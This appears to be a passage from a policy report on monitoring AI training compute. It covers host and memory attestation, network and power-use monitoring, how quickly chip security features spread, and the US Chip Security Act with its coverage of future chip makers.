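Most alternative hardware works alongside ordinary digital hardware, as Q.ANT's optical processors do. Regulators could therefore put the checks in the host computer, and modern server CPUs already have protected areas that can sign a record of the software they run. But an owner could move the optical card to an unmonitored host unless the card were designed to work only with monitored hosts.

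Checks could also be placed in memory and networks. Training with light would still need large digital memories for the weights, and those memories could carry their own keys. Engineers have also begun to consider security for chips that compute inside memory. The agenda of a workshop held by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, included a Qualcomm talk on confidential computing with such memory. A network monitor could recognise large, regular exchanges of data between machines, though developers could compress or delay them.

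Software can also identify training from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites a test in which the software was right 95 per cent of the time across ten types of model. The test used data from a cooperative computing centre, and nobody has systematically tested the method on developers trying to hide their training. Software trained on GPU data would need retraining for new hardware.

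Electricity meters work with any machine, and utilities already have them. Training the open language model BLOOM in 2022 took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. But a meter cannot distinguish AI from a weather simulation, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring raises false alarms. Estimating computation from power use also requires knowing the hardware, because chips differ in efficiency, by a factor of nine in the comparison of IBM's NorthPole cards with H100s.

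Governments are starting to collect data on data centres' energy use. A US law on energy permits requires data centres to report theirs to the Energy Information Administration (Mint's *What's in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump's Desk*). President Trump signed it on 3 December 2026 (AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*). Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). For unfamiliar hardware, inspectors would also need to examine the machines in person.

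### How long a new feature takes to spread

Controls built into new chips would not affect chips already installed. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If work had begun in April 2026, they would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari suggests that governments could lose their influence over chip manufacturing between about 2032 and 2036, but these dates come from illustrative scenarios, not forecasts.

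Fast growth in sales shortens the wait. If the computing power sold each year is *g* times that of the year before, chips from the latest *n* years make up this share of all the computing power ever sold:

share = 1 − 1 ÷ gⁿ

| Years since the feature arrived | Sales grow 2.5-fold a year | Sales grow 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 33% |
| 2 | 84% | 56% |
| 4 | 97% | 80% |

Epoch AI estimates that computing power has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, most computing power would have a new security feature within a year of its introduction, sooner than the four-year estimate implies. But developers use leading chips for frontier models for about four years, and owners can keep them for less demanding work afterwards. A few thousand old H100s would be enough for a training run at the European Union's threshold. New security features would therefore do more to control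 frontier development than to stop the spread of a fixed level of capability.

Software checks can spread much faster than hardware ones because they also work on chips already sold. Almost no alternative chips are in use yet, so if governments set requirements before these chips sell widely, few unprotected machines will need replacing.

### The Chip Security Act

The leading American proposal on chip security is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which focuses on chips' location. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, originally wanted rules that would both track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up (Reuters, 2025). In July 2025, the administration's AI plan also recommended exploring location checks (Reuters' *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to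 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*).

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could meet the bill's requirements. Nvidia did not confirm this, but its own tracking scheme makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend. The cost to the government would be small, as CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need ten more staff, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031.

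Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the bill in the annual defence package on 3 December 2026. Congress has passed the package every year for half a century, but it still has to pass this one, and the final text has not appeared. Nvidia runs the only large trial under way. It is not a government pilot, but Nvidia will use it to verify chips during Commerce Department audits.

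A June version of the bill, Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. Inspections, sworn inventories from reliable companies and signals to a trusted server would qualify. The text does not direct the department to require off-switches or physical changes to chips for location checks. It therefore relies on measures that depend least on how a chip computes.

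*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the department could take about four years to require stronger mechanisms, with two for its first assessment and up to two more after that. Rehman, who writes as a non-lawyer, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require short notice, so owners could have time to move chips back before inspectors arrive.

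### Makers that do not yet exist

The June text covers chips and computers under the existing AI export entries, as well as "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items" for data centres. If the Commerce Department read that wording broadly, it could include an optical processor that entry 3A090 does not cover. The text excludes CPUs, and chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

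A law can set conditions that any future maker must meet before exporting a chip, though it cannot make an unknown company redesign one. The most durable condition would be based on what a machine does. For example, any data-centre machine that ran a standard language model above a set speed would need a unique key and would have to answer location checks. The maker could decide where to put the key. The November 2026 rule already requires factories and packaging companies to have a licence to ship advanced chips for designers that are neither approved nor authorised, as Holland & Knight explain. The bureau could make security features a condition of approval, so that the requirement would apply to a new designer before its first product leaves the factory.

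Neither approach would cover an analogue chip that a Chinese company designed, made at 40 nanometres and sold in China without American technology. If such chips became common abroad, American chipmakers would complain that they alone had to include tracking. Under the June text, the Commerce Department could waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its other export powers had not solved the problem.
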